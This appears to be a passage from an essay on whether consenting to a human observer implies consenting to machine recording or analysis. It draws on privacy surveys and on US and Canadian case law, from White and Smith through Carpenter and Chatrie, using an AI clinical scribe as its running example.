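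These reactions may already have changed. Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, when it was easier to believe that software couldn't follow a conversation. A program that seems to understand Ana might make her less afraid of being misread, but it might also seem more capable of judging her. Raveendhran and Fast suspect that human-like features make tracking technology less welcome for that reason. If they are right, scribes could lose some of their advantage over people as the software gets better at following conversations.

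### The same camera with different software

Most street cameras can run new software without looking any different. In *Did you know this camera tracks your mood?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021) studied how people feel about this by following 123 people, recruited mainly around Pittsburgh, for ten days each in 2019. When participants visited a place such as a shop, a gym or a library, an app detected the visit and described how cameras there might be operating. Participants said whether they would allow it, and answered further questions in the evening. They responded to 2,328 scenarios, usually judging a place where they had just been.

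People would have allowed an ordinary security camera, with no analysis of the video, in close to 70 percent of cases. They would have allowed a camera that predicted how productive employees were in barely 20 percent. Zhang and colleagues compared the odds of refusal, meaning the chance that a person refuses divided by the chance that they allow it. Compared with the ordinary camera, the odds were 5.5 times as high for face recognition that replaced ID cards and up to 29 times as high for predictions of people's health. Someone with a 30 percent chance of refusing the ordinary camera would therefore have about a 70 percent chance of refusing the face recognition and up to a 93 percent chance of refusing the health predictions.

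People weren't significantly more likely to refuse a camera if its software detected petty crime or counted visitors anonymously. Anonymity didn't always reassure them, though. They were more likely to refuse advertisements based on demographic features such as race than advertisements aimed at them individually, and some interviewees called the demographic kind profiling.

This seems to count against the parity view, because the camera captured the same thing each time and people cared a great deal about how the footage was used. But the study included no human observers, so a defender could reply that people accepted some uses because they already accept them from humans. Security guards look out for petty crime, for example, and ushers count visitors. People might also refuse to let a manager stand behind them all day estimating their productivity. If so, Zhang and colleagues measured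 objections to purposes, and the parity view survives as long as it limits the machine to the purpose people accepted from the human.

Text allows a more direct comparison between human and machine observation. In July 2016, 268 people with public Twitter accounts answered an online survey about how they would feel if an academic researcher used one of their tweets under various conditions.

| Condition | Very or somewhat uncomfortable |
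|---|---|
| A computer program analyzes the tweet and no human researcher reads it | 17% |
| It is one of millions of tweets | 21% |
| Human researchers read it | 37% |
| It is one of a few dozen tweets | 47% |
| Researchers also analyze the user's public profile | 55% |
| The user had deleted it | 64% |
| Nobody tells the user about the study | 67% |

More than twice as many people were uncomfortable with a human reader as with a program. On this evidence, someone who had accepted human readers would have little reason to complain that a program was worse. But the survey question described a program that only analyzed a tweet. Discomfort was much higher when researchers also examined the person's profile or used a tweet the person had tried to withdraw, and a program can do both to millions of people. The respondents were paid online workers, mostly in the United States, so their answers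 may not represent Twitter users in general.

*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 293 possible bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in mainland China. It asked about the same device in six scenarios, in places such as a street, a gym and a meeting room. Wearers thought recording was more reasonable than not in every scenario, even among strangers at the gym. On a seven-point scale, bystanders' concern about their privacy averaged 5.07, while wearers' concern about bystanders' privacy averaged 4.59. Wearers with more experience of the glasses were less concerned, but bystanders' concern stayed high regardless of how familiar they were with the glasses.

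Disagreements about control were also largest in the gym, where bystanders wanted more say over sharing, and more chance to agree beforehand, than wearers were willing to offer. Only 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers thought the small recording light on such glasses was enough. Someone who chooses to use a device is therefore a poor judge of what the people around it would accept. A doctor who has used a scribe for a year may likewise struggle to imagine how it feels to a new patient.

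### What national surveys measure

National surveys reach more people but usually ask about a technology without naming a human alternative. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes a survey of UK adults that the research agency ran in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It used a panel that gives a cross-section of the population a known chance of selection. The survey had 3,513 respondents, according to Say (2025) in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI*.

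A British government report, *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, cites the survey's finding that 91 percent of the public thought face recognition was beneficial for policing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* reports that 39 percent were concerned about the same use. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30 percent must have held both views. A police force could accurately quote the first figure, and a civil liberties group the second.

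Concern also differs widely between groups, which the national figure doesn't show. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, 57 percent of Black respondents and 52 percent of Asian respondents were concerned about police face recognition. False matches can affect some groups more than others, so the differences in concern may reflect unequal risk as well as different preferences.

The wording of a question matters too. The government report's statement that around 70 percent of people supported police use of face recognition in criminal investigations comes from a 2019 Ada Lovelace Institute survey. The Nuffield Foundation's *British public want restrictions on the use of facial recognition technology* reports that 49 percent supported its use in day-to-day policing with appropriate safeguards, and that 77 percent were uncomfortable with shops using it to track customers. More recently, the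 ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that 65 percent of people were comfortable with facial recognition, but many people in its focus groups were thinking of everyday uses such as unlocking a phone. The question "Are you comfortable with facial recognition?" covers both a phone that checks one face against its owner's, at the owner's request, and a shop camera that may search for every customer who walks in.

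Americans are more pessimistic when asked about their data. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed US adults on February 17–23, 2026, and asked whether the increased use of AI would make people's personal information more secure, less secure or not much different. Seventy-one percent said less secure, 3 percent said more secure, 10 percent expected little difference and 16 percent weren't sure. The question is about security, so people might have answered it with hackers in mind. Someone could believe that AI makes their data less secure and still be happy for a scribe to take notes, or trust the clinic's security completely and still not want to be recorded.

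### From comfort to consent

On Dougherty's evidential account, surveys can help show what Ana's consent covers. It would be most useful to ask patients what they think they are agreeing to when they let a student sit in. If nearly all of them said this included a recording, a clinic would have some reason to interpret a patient's consent that way when she hadn't mentioned recording. Most surveys measure whether people are comfortable with a technology, but people can be comfortable with a technology without having agreed to its use.

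If a shop relied on Zhang and colleagues' 70 percent comfort figure and treated silence as permission for an ordinary camera, about three in ten of the customers it filmed would have refused. A clinic doesn't have to guess which group Ana belongs to, because she is in the room and staff can ask her. The majority can't waive her claim for her, though its comfort may make a mistake about her more understandable.

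People who would agree to the use of their data often still want to be asked. In the Twitter survey, 53 percent said they would let a university researcher use a tweet if asked, 14 percent said they wouldn't, and the rest said it would depend. Yet 65 percent thought that researchers shouldn't use tweets without permission. A researcher who didn't ask because most people would say yes would be going against the majority's view on permission.

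People may also act differently from how they say they would. Only 29 percent of the same Twitter users would have opted out of all academic research, though 65 percent wanted researchers to get permission. Both answers can be sincere, since a person can want to be asked and expect to say yes. Raveendhran and Fast's students made a choice they believed would have consequences, but most of the other evidence comes from people imagining jobs, products or places. Zhang and colleagues' participants became somewhat more likely to refuse as the ten days went on, perhaps because they had thought more about what cameras could do.

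People's comfort with observation is better evidence of consent when it is informed than when it rests on a mistake. King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, based on a survey of over 2,000 adults in June 2025, found significant gaps in people's knowledge of how little regulation there was. Someone who accepts a camera because they assume strict rules govern it hasn't agreed to a loosely regulated one. Raveendhran and Fast give a similar warning about their own results, that tracking by an algorithm may feel less threatening because no one seems to be judging, even when the company stores the data and shares it with others. The same may be true of the internet users in Tokson's survey.

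People put up with things they can't easily refuse, so their behavior isn't always better evidence than a survey. In Wang and colleagues' workplace scenario, 35 percent of bystanders said they would passively accept the glasses, compared with 10 to 15 percent in most of the other scenarios. The researchers suggest that workplace dynamics may discourage people from resisting. In their hospital scenario, the wearer was a stranger, whom a patient could avoid or ask to stop. Ana depends on the doctor who is recording her, so her silence is probably more like an employee's.

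## Does speaking to a person mean accepting a recorder or an automated reader?

Courts have been ruling on silences like Ana's for decades. In the simplest cases, a person spoke willingly to someone and later learned that a device had also picked up the conversation, or that a machine had replaced a human go-between. Most of the rulings decide whether police needed a warrant, not whether the speaker consented, and they don't bind a private clinic. But the judges still had to decide whether someone who accepts a human listener gives up any objection to a machine receiving the same words.

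### An informer with a transmitter

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that federal agents had searched Katz when they recorded his calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth. Since then, courts have asked whether the police invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy, meaning one that the person actually had and that society is prepared to accept as reasonable. In *United States v. White* (1971), the Court considered a case where, unlike in *Katz*, the person listening to the defendant had helped the agents.

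In 1965 and 1966 James White made incriminating remarks about drugs to Harvey Jackson, a government informer wearing a hidden radio transmitter. Agents listened to eight conversations, some in Jackson's home and one in White's. The prosecution couldn't find Jackson in time for the trial, so the agents told the jury what they had heard, and the jury convicted White. An appeals court threw out the conviction, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. White had chosen to talk to Jackson, but the agents who testified had listened without his knowledge.

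Four justices saw no constitutional difference between an informer reporting a conversation and recording it. Their opinion, by Justice Byron White, starts from earlier rulings that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect people who confide in a friend who turns out to be working for the police. The friend may write down the conversation and testify about it. The justices reasoned that if this invades no protected expectation, neither does recording or transmitting the conversation. They doubted that someone who suspected a companion of informing would speak differently if he also suspected a transmitter. They also thought that a defendant who can't keep out an informer's testimony has no right to keep out a more accurate version of it.

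This reasoning is close to the parity view, but it didn't have a majority. Justice Hugo Black voted for the same result because he thought the Amendment didn't cover eavesdropping at all, and Justice William Brennan because the Court had decided not to apply *Katz* to earlier surveillance. Four justices thought the transmitter made no difference, while Brennan and the three dissenters thought the police needed a warrant to use it. Brennan would have required one even for an agent's own tape recorder. American courts have generally followed Justice White's opinion anyway.

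### A third ear

Justice John Marshall Harlan, who dissented, had helped create the rule. In 1963 he wrote the Court's opinion in *Lopez v. United States*, which let prosecutors use a government agent's secret tape of a man offering him a bribe. Harlan reasoned that the man had taken the risk that his offer would be accurately recounted in court, "whether by faultless memory or mechanical recording." Eight years later he admitted that his new view might undermine that reasoning.

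Harlan still accepted that people risk being betrayed by a listener. But an unaided listener may miss a remark, forget it or report it badly. A transmitter prevents these failures and adds listeners the speaker doesn't know about. He argued that if bugging became common, people would weigh their words, and everyday talk would lose the frivolous and defiant remarks people make because they expect others to forget them.

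Harlan also questioned deriving people's rights from the risks they run. The risks of talking depend partly on what the law allows the police to do, so he thought judges have to ask which risks people *should* have to run. He wanted to weigh a practice's effect on people's sense of security against its usefulness to the police. For bugging by third parties, he thought the police needed at least a warrant.

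Neither side offered much evidence about how people talk when they fear a transmitter. The plurality called the idea that they would talk differently speculative, while Harlan thought it hardly needed support. The two sides also had different speakers in mind. An informer can ruin a drug dealer with or without a transmitter, so the plurality may well be right about dealers. Ana has little to fear from a trainee who half remembers a remark about drinking, but more to fear from a recording that her brother's employer might one day hear.

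Harlan objected mainly to the extra listeners, and he thought a participant's own recorder might be different. By that reasoning, an automated scribe that keeps the audio of an appointment on the clinic's computer is less of a problem than one that streams it to a supplier whose staff can listen.

### The automatic operator

Jackson's transmitter was used alongside a human listener, whereas the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) involved a machine that had replaced one. After a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore in 1976, she began to get threatening calls from someone who said he was the robber. The police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, had the phone company install a pen register, a device that recorded the numbers he dialed but no sound. It showed a call to McDonough, which helped the police get a warrant to search his home. The Court held 5–3 that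 using the pen register was not a search.

Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion relied on the third-party doctrine. Blackmun wrote that when Smith gave the number to the phone company, he accepted the risk that the company would pass it on. It didn't matter that no employee had heard the number, because the switching equipment was "merely the modern counterpart of the operator" who used to connect calls by hand. Smith conceded that he couldn't have complained if he had used an operator. The Court has since limited the third-party doctrine for location data in *Carpenter v. United States*.

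Smith replied that an operator might remember any number she heard, whereas the equipment kept only what the company had programmed it to keep, and that phone companies didn't usually record local calls like his. Blackmun answered that the company was free to record the number whether or not it did, and that constitutional protection shouldn't depend on how a company bills its customers.

The comparison with an operator is sound in that the equipment needed the same number for the same purpose, like the blind doctor's screen reader. But this shows only that the machine may have the number, as the operator did. The police also needed the company to be entitled to pass the number on to them, and that is just as open to question when the operator is human. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that people who disclose something for a limited business purpose needn't expect it to be passed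 on. He added that callers hadn't really chosen the risk, since the alternative was to do without a phone. And if running a risk were enough to lose protection, the government could take it away just by announcing that it would monitor people's calls.

Blackmun's answer about memory doesn't fit the clinic well. If what matters is what a machine could have kept, live captions that vanish from a screen expose Ana as much as a recording does, provided the device could have saved them. But she has much more reason to care about what the device actually keeps.

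Other judges have treated automated reading as different from human reading. In *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin compares Smith's case with *Warshak v. United States*. In *Warshak*, a federal appeals court said that a computer scan of e-mails for viruses or pornography had little bearing on people's expectation of privacy in what they wrote. The full court vacated the ruling in 2008 on other grounds. Bellovin also considers a case where a warrant doesn't allow the police to inspect the contents of messages, so they use software to filter out what they may not see. Most of us would say the police couldn't use people to do this filtering, because the people would have to read the messages. So a machine and a person aren't interchangeable in general, even if they were for the number Smith dialed.

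### Canada and the secret recorder

In *R. v. Sanelli, Duarte and Fasciano* (1990), usually known as *R. v. Duarte*, the Supreme Court of Canada considered *White* and reached the opposite conclusion. Mario Duarte had talked about drugs with an informer and an undercover officer while hidden equipment recorded them. Both listeners knew about the recording, and the Criminal Code allowed the recording of a private conversation if one party agreed. The Court held that police who make such recordings without a warrant violate the protection against unreasonable searches in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It still admitted the recordings as evidence and dismissed Duarte's appeal, because the police had acted in good faith and could have obtained authorization from a judge.

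Justice Gérard La Forest, writing for six of the seven judges, accepted that people have to live with the risk that a friend is an informer. The Charter, he wrote in a passage quoted by the legal research company Alexi, doesn't protect people against "a poor choice of friends." But he thought the risk of a permanent electronic record was of a different order from the risk that a listener will repeat what was said, and that accepting the risk of being repeated doesn't mean accepting the risk of being recorded. On his view, secretly recording a private conversation is a search unless everyone taking part has expressly agreed to it.

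La Forest's rule binds the police, however, not doctors or friends. Colombo concluded in *The Right to Privacy in Verbal Communication* (1990) that Canadians could legally record their own phone calls in secret and make most of them public. An Ontario judge had found an invasion of privacy when someone taped a call and broadcast it, but Colombo points out that the judge didn't make clear whether the invasion was the taping, the broadcast or both.

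This limit raises a doubt about La Forest's reasoning. A neighbor's tape lasts as long as a police tape, so if people don't accept being recorded when they talk to someone, they don't accept it from neighbors either. The rule for the police must therefore rest partly on the special power of the state.

In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Jarvis* (2019), the majority extended the distinction to a case between individuals. Ryan Jarvis, a high school English teacher, used a camera hidden in a pen to film female students in the school's common areas. According to CTV News, he recorded 27 students aged 14 to 18 while talking to them. Prosecutors charged him with voyeurism, which in Canada includes secretly watching or recording someone for a sexual purpose when that person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Jarvis argued that the students had no such expectation because they knew people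 could see them. He also argued that it is never relevant whether the accused recorded someone or merely looked.

All nine judges agreed that the students had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the Court convicted him. Chief Justice Richard Wagner, writing for a majority of six, said that recording someone is "fundamentally different" from observing them in passing. A recording can capture detail that the eye misses, and the person who made it can study, edit and share it. Wagner pointed out that people who undress for a sexual partner expect the partner to see them but not to film them in secret. Similarly, a woman in a communal changing room expects the other women there to see her, but not to be filmed by a camera hidden in the air vent.

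The other three judges raised the same doubt in legal terms. They didn't think Charter cases should guide the reading of a criminal offense, because the Charter protects citizens from the much greater power of the police.

We can't tell from *Jarvis* how much the camera mattered by itself, because Wagner also relied on the students' age, their trust in a teacher, a school board policy against such filming and the videos' focus on their breasts. The offense also covers secret watching, so a teacher who spied on students through a peephole might have committed it without a device. Wagner accepted that people in public places should expect some kinds of recording. The ruling strongly supports a student who objects to a hidden camera, but it gives much less support to a patient who objects to her doctor using a visible phone to write notes.

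The Canadian approach also gives less protection to people who write. In *R. v. Mills* (2019), a police officer posed online as a 14-year-old girl and used software to save screenshots of the conversations. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction of the man who wrote to her, though the judges gave different reasons. Two of them thought the screenshots were only copies of a record he had helped create by writing. Sending a message already puts the words in a lasting form, so the sender has less reason than a speaker to hope that they won't be kept.

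### One risk, two descriptions

The deeper disagreement between La Forest and the plurality in *White* is about how to describe the speaker's risk. Roughly, the plurality compared the information that reached the police, while La Forest compared the risks that the speaker took. But the plurality also discussed risk, and the Canadian court rejected what it called "risk analysis," by which it meant asking only whether people exposed themselves to an intrusion.

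The plurality held that White took the risk that the police would learn what he said. Described that way, the transmitter adds nothing to the risk, because Jackson could have told them. Harlan thought White took the risk that Jackson would report on him, perhaps inaccurately, but not the risk that strangers would hear every word as he said it. Both descriptions fit the same conversation, so O'Neill's point about consent applies to risk too.

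Comparing the information is simple, and it explains why nobody should mind the trainee's hearing aid. But the comparison works only if the information is the same, and the plurality cast doubt on this by praising recordings for their accuracy. They could reply that an accurate recording reveals no new fact about White and only gives the jury better grounds for believing one already revealed. I don't think that reply works for Ana, since her exact words and tone may reveal a worry about her brother that a summary would leave out.

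A trainee with a perfect memory is a harder case for the other side. Suppose she types up the whole appointment word for word that evening. A judge who compares information would treat her transcript like the program's. La Forest apparently has to treat her as an ordinary listener, although her transcript is as complete as the program's and lasts as long. He could answer that such memories are so rare that people needn't take them into account, while anyone can record with a phone. Ana could also deny that the trainee had remembered correctly, but she would find it much harder to dispute a recording of her own voice.

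If judges looked only at the risks people actually run, everyone would lose protection as hidden cameras became cheaper and spread. Wagner rejected this, writing that people may come to fear hidden cameras in places where nobody could have filmed them before, but they don't waive their objection by being afraid. He thought judges should instead ask what people can reasonably expect under society's norms of conduct. This helps, but norms also shift, sometimes because a device has spread. His approach therefore protects people from a common practice only if judges are willing to say the practice is wrong.

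### Writing to a Gmail user

The difference that mattered most to La Forest doesn't exist in e-mail, because everyone who uses it expects the recipient to have a lasting copy. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh of the federal court for the Northern District of California heard a group of lawsuits over Gmail, in which the plaintiffs accused Google of illegally intercepting e-mail. Google's software automatically scanned messages to help choose advertisements and, they alleged, to build profiles of users. Some of the plaintiffs didn't use Gmail and had only exchanged messages with people who did. They had accepted a human recipient but had never agreed to Google's terms.

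Google argued that they had nevertheless implicitly consented. It cited *Smith* and compared them to someone who writes to a business colleague and can't be surprised when the colleague's assistant opens the letter.

Koh refused to dismiss most of the claims. She rejected the theory that people consent to interception for any purpose just by exchanging e-mail with a Gmail user, and thought it would leave little of the rule against interception. She also found that Google's terms hadn't clearly told its users that it would scan their messages for advertising or profiles. At that stage of a lawsuit a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so she hadn't found that Google broke the law.

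She did dismiss a claim under a California law against recording confidential communications, because people who send e-mail know that it leaves a record. Her ruling thus separates recording from automated analysis, though a scribe does both. A sender may have to expect that a copy will be kept without having agreed to let a company's software analyze it for advertising.

Google's comparison with an assistant fits a spam filter fairly well, since both open the mail on the recipient's behalf, but it fits advertising badly. Letter writers would also object to a human assistant who opened their letters, noted their interests and used the notes to sell advertising for her own business. So a defender of the parity view can agree with Koh, because the software did more than even a permitted human reader may do.

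In March 2014 Koh refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class because the court would have had to examine what each person knew about the scanning. Some might have learned of it from Google's disclosures or news reports and kept writing to Gmail users. The case ended that year without a trial. In 2015 people without Gmail accounts sued again, in *Matera v. Google*. Google announced in June 2017 that it would stop scanning consumer Gmail messages to personalize advertisements, and Koh approved a settlement of the second case in 2018. Neither case produced a final judgment on whether people who write to a Gmail user accept an automated reader. Plaintiffs have since brought similar suits over AI call assistants and note-takers.

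Koh's two main rulings are consistent. If each person gives or withholds consent individually, sending an e-mail can't prove that everybody consented, though some people may have consented even without a clear notice. But the second ruling made it much harder for people to benefit from the first. A company that scans millions of people's messages in the same way can still require them to sue one at a time, because some of them may have known about the scanning.

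## When does watching at scale go beyond what people accept by going out in public?

Ana chose her doctor, but she doesn't choose who sees her drive to the clinic. Anyone on the sidewalk, including a police officer, can see her car, and they don't need her permission if they have no duty to look away. The parity view also permits a camera on a pole, and one at every junction in the country. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in 1983 and has since moved away from it. Justice Elena Kagan recounts much of that history in her majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a case about phone records.

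### A beeper on the open road

Under the test that grew out of *Katz*, the police "search" someone when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. To search for evidence of a crime, they usually need a warrant, and a judge may issue one only if there is a fair probability that they will find evidence where they want to look. If an action isn't a search, the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict it, and the police can do it to anyone, with or without a reason.

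In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper, a simple radio transmitter, in a drum of chemicals and used its signal to help follow the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this wasn't a search, because a person driving on public roads has no reasonable expectation of privacy in movements that anyone along the way could see. The defendant warned that the police would then be free to track any citizen. The Court answered that "different constitutional principles" might apply if the police ever used such methods as a dragnet. A year later, it held that using a beeper to learn what was inside a private home *was* a search.

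The reasoning in *Knotts* works well for one trip, since a single team of officers could have watched all of it. Extending it to a month of trips requires another premise, that anyone allowed to see each part of a person's movements is also allowed to have the complete record. Much of the later argument is about that premise.

### Public in principle, hard to find in practice

The Court had doubts about a similar premise in 1989, in a case about government files. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, journalists requested the FBI's record of one man's arrests and convictions under the Freedom of Information Act. Most of those events were already public in a courthouse or a local police station, but the Court still let the FBI withhold its record. Justice John Paul Stevens saw a vast difference between records that a diligent search might find in archives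 around the country and a computerized summary in one place. He said the scattered records had "practical obscurity", meaning they were open to everyone but so hard to collect that hardly anyone would.

The case was about releasing a file, and the Court didn't object to the FBI compiling it. But Stevens's point also applies to Ana's car, because her trips are all public, and until recently nobody could have looked them up.

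In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. A majority ruled against them because they had trespassed on the car. Five justices, in two separate opinions, also thought that tracking a car for that long intruded on privacy, even though the car had been on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that following someone for a long time used to be "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people reasonably expected the police not to do it.

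An appeals court had already reasoned in the same case that a month of movements reveals more than the separate trips do. Under this reasoning, called the mosaic theory, many lawful observations can together amount to a search. Suppose the trainee notices Ana's brother's car outside an alcohol treatment center. He could be a patient, a visitor or a plumber. A record showing the car there at seven every Tuesday evening would make the trainee much surer which he was, even though anyone on the street could have made each observation.

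### What it cost to follow someone

In a 2014 article in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online forum, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated the costs behind Alito's point. A covert tail by five officers in five cars cost $275 an hour, by their estimate, while a GPS device used for 28 days cost about 36 cents an hour. Over the 672 hours in *Jones*, the tail would cost about $185,000 and the device about $240. They proposed a rule of thumb that a new technique probably violates people's expectations if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one it replaces. By their figures, a beeper cut the cost of a covert tail by more than half but less than 90 percent, so the rule is consistent with both *Knotts* and *Jones*.

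The rule is weak as a legal test because if each new device is nine times cheaper than the last, two steps make tracking 81 times cheaper without either step breaking the rule. But the figures explain well why people felt safe. A police department that has to spend $185,000 to follow one driver will want a good reason, and it can't follow the whole town. The price limited police tracking without the need for a law, and it protected Ana whether or not she asked for that protection or knew she had it.

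### From the car to the phone

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained a robbery suspect's cell-site records, which show roughly where a phone is each time it connects to the network. The Court held, 5–4, that getting seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. The records also let police trace past movements, so they didn't have to decide in advance whom to follow. As Kagan summarizes the decision, everyone with a phone was under this kind of surveillance, suspect or not. The Court left open whether police could obtain less than a week of records without a warrant.

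In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which includes Maryland, applied *Carpenter* to aerial surveillance. Planes hired by the Baltimore police had photographed about 90 percent of the city for around 12 hours a day. People appeared only as dots, and the planes couldn't track them overnight. The court held that looking through the images was a search, because police could follow a dot home or match it with footage from cameras on the ground to work out who the person was and where else they had been. The dissenting judges thought that a record with a gap every night didn't capture the whole of anyone's movements. Judges have since disagreed about tracking license plates on similar grounds.

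### The robbery in Midlothian

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot with $195,000. Security footage seemed to show him talking on a cell phone as he approached. The police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to say whose phones were in a certain area at a certain time. They sent it to Google, whose Location History service logged a phone's position every two minutes or so. The warrant set out three steps:

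1. Google supplied location data, without names, for every phone within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google gave their names.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie. His phone had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential neighborhood right after it. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Some of the nine had traveled to homes, a school and a hospital during the two hours.

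On June 29, 2026, the Court held, 6–3, that the police had searched Chatrie when they acquired his data. Five justices supported the majority opinion, and Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. Kagan argued that Location History let the police look back at any person or place with no real effort, and that it was more precise and more personal than the records in *Carpenter*. People used it as a diary, to recall a restaurant or check how far they had walked.

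The government replied that two hours of movements reveal little, and cited *Knotts*. Kagan answered that even a single trip can be private, such as one to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer. She added that the Court had never made the Fourth Amendment depend on how much the police learn. The police in *Katz* recorded only 18 minutes of conversation, and an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The two hours also came from a database of nearly everything the phone had done. She thought being able to choose exactly which two hours to look at helped the police and didn't limit their power.

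The government had also conceded that tracking someone into a private home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan replied that an officer can't know beforehand where the data will lead, so whether something is a search can't depend on what the officer finds.

### Turning on Location History

Chatrie had turned on Location History himself, so the government argued that the third-party doctrine covered his data, as it had covered bank records in 1976 and dialed numbers in *Smith*. In *Carpenter*, the Court had refused to apply the doctrine to cell-site records, partly because nobody can use a phone without creating them. Location History, by contrast, was optional, and the government said only about a third of Google's account holders had enabled it.

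Kagan doubted that figure, and gave two reasons why it didn't matter. One was the way Google asked people to turn the service on. Google prompted them repeatedly, when they opened an account and again when they set up an app, and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without the service. It didn't tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them, or that the police might get the data. The service kept running even if the user deleted the app that had started it.

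Her other reason was that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something. Sending an e-mail or saving a photo also puts private material on a company's servers. If people gave up their protection against the police each time they did one of these things, they could keep it only by not using their phones.

If the problem was the prompt, a company could fix it by writing a better one. Alito, who dissented, pointed out that Google's policies said it could share location data with law enforcement, so some users may have known. But the second reason applies even to a user who has read every word of the prompt and policies, because under it, ordinary phone use does not count as handing information over.

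Before the ruling, Stanford law professor Orin Kerr (not the Kerr who wrote about Xavier the robot) sided with the government on this point. His *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) argued that Chatrie had no claim under *Carpenter* because he had opted in. That follows if opting in means accepting whatever Google may lawfully do with the data. But on Dougherty's evidential account, switching on a travel diary is good evidence that a user permits Google to keep the diary and poor evidence that he permits detectives to read it. The majority didn't dispute that Chatrie had let Google store his movements, but it denied that this counted as letting the police have them.

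Gorsuch reached a similar result through property law. He thought that Location History belonged to the user because Google's terms called it the user's information and let the user edit or delete it. A driver who gives his keys to a valet lets the valet do certain things with the car but still owns it. Alito answered that nobody owns the facts about where he has been. He argued that if Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, the police could have asked his proofreader whether it put him at the credit union. The comparison works for a single witness who happens to know something, but it fits Google less well because over 500 million people had turned on Location History.

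The Court didn't overrule the bank case, so the third-party doctrine survives, but its scope is now unclear. Alito noted that card payments can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist as clearly as a phone can. He asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. Gorsuch wondered whether the majority was giving the doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through apps.

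### What the Court left open, and the dissents

The Court left open whether the search was lawful and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to consider whether probable cause supported the warrant and whether it was specific enough at each step. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have held that the second and third steps failed, because the police chose whom to look at more closely without going back to a judge. The appeals court may still admit the evidence if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has moved Location History onto users' own devices and says it can no longer answer such warrants, which is one reason Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case.

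On the main question, Alito argued that *Carpenter* had rested on three facts missing from Chatrie's case. The records in *Carpenter* covered at least a week, they showed everywhere a person went, and that person couldn't avoid creating them. Chatrie's records covered two hours around a public place, and he had volunteered them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who said she did not object to *Carpenter*, agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had disclosed to Google.

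Gorsuch asked, as a defender of the parity view would, why digital tracking for an hour or two invades someone's privacy when an officer could have tailed him for the same two hours. Kagan's best answer is that no officer was there. To tail Chatrie, the police would have had to suspect him before the robbery. To match what they got from Google, they would have had to tail everyone who later turned out to be near the credit union. With a database, the police can get the same two hours of information about people they become curious about only later.

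### Plate readers in Norfolk

*Chatrie* concerned phones, which people carry indoors, so it doesn't settle what the police may record on the street. That dispute is mostly about automated license plate readers, cameras that photograph passing cars and log the plate, time and place. The best-known supplier, Flock Safety, has about 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to the Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*. Police can also search for a car by description, such as a dark SUV with a damaged rear bumper.

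Norfolk, Virginia, has 176 license plate readers. Two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city with the help of the Institute for Justice (2025), a law firm that campaigns against warrantless use of plate readers. Schneier (2025), in *Flok License Plate Surveillance*, repeats the lawsuit's claim that the cameras recorded Schmidt 526 times between mid-February and early July, though the court later used lower totals. In 2025 a judge let the case proceed, writing that a reasonable person could think the system violated society's expectations.

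In January 2026 the court ruled for the city in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*. It held that the cameras didn't capture the whole of anyone's movements, because they record cars only at fixed points on public roads and don't follow them in between. Comparing the three kinds of record shows why a judge might think so:

| Record | Where it places someone | How often | Follows people indoors? |
|---|---|---|---|
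| Cell-site records in *Carpenter* | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | 101 times a day on average | Yes |
| Google Location History in *Chatrie* | Within about 20 meters, sometimes on a particular floor | About 720 times a day | Yes |
| Norfolk's plate readers | A car passing a fixed camera | About four times a day, by Schmidt's count | No |

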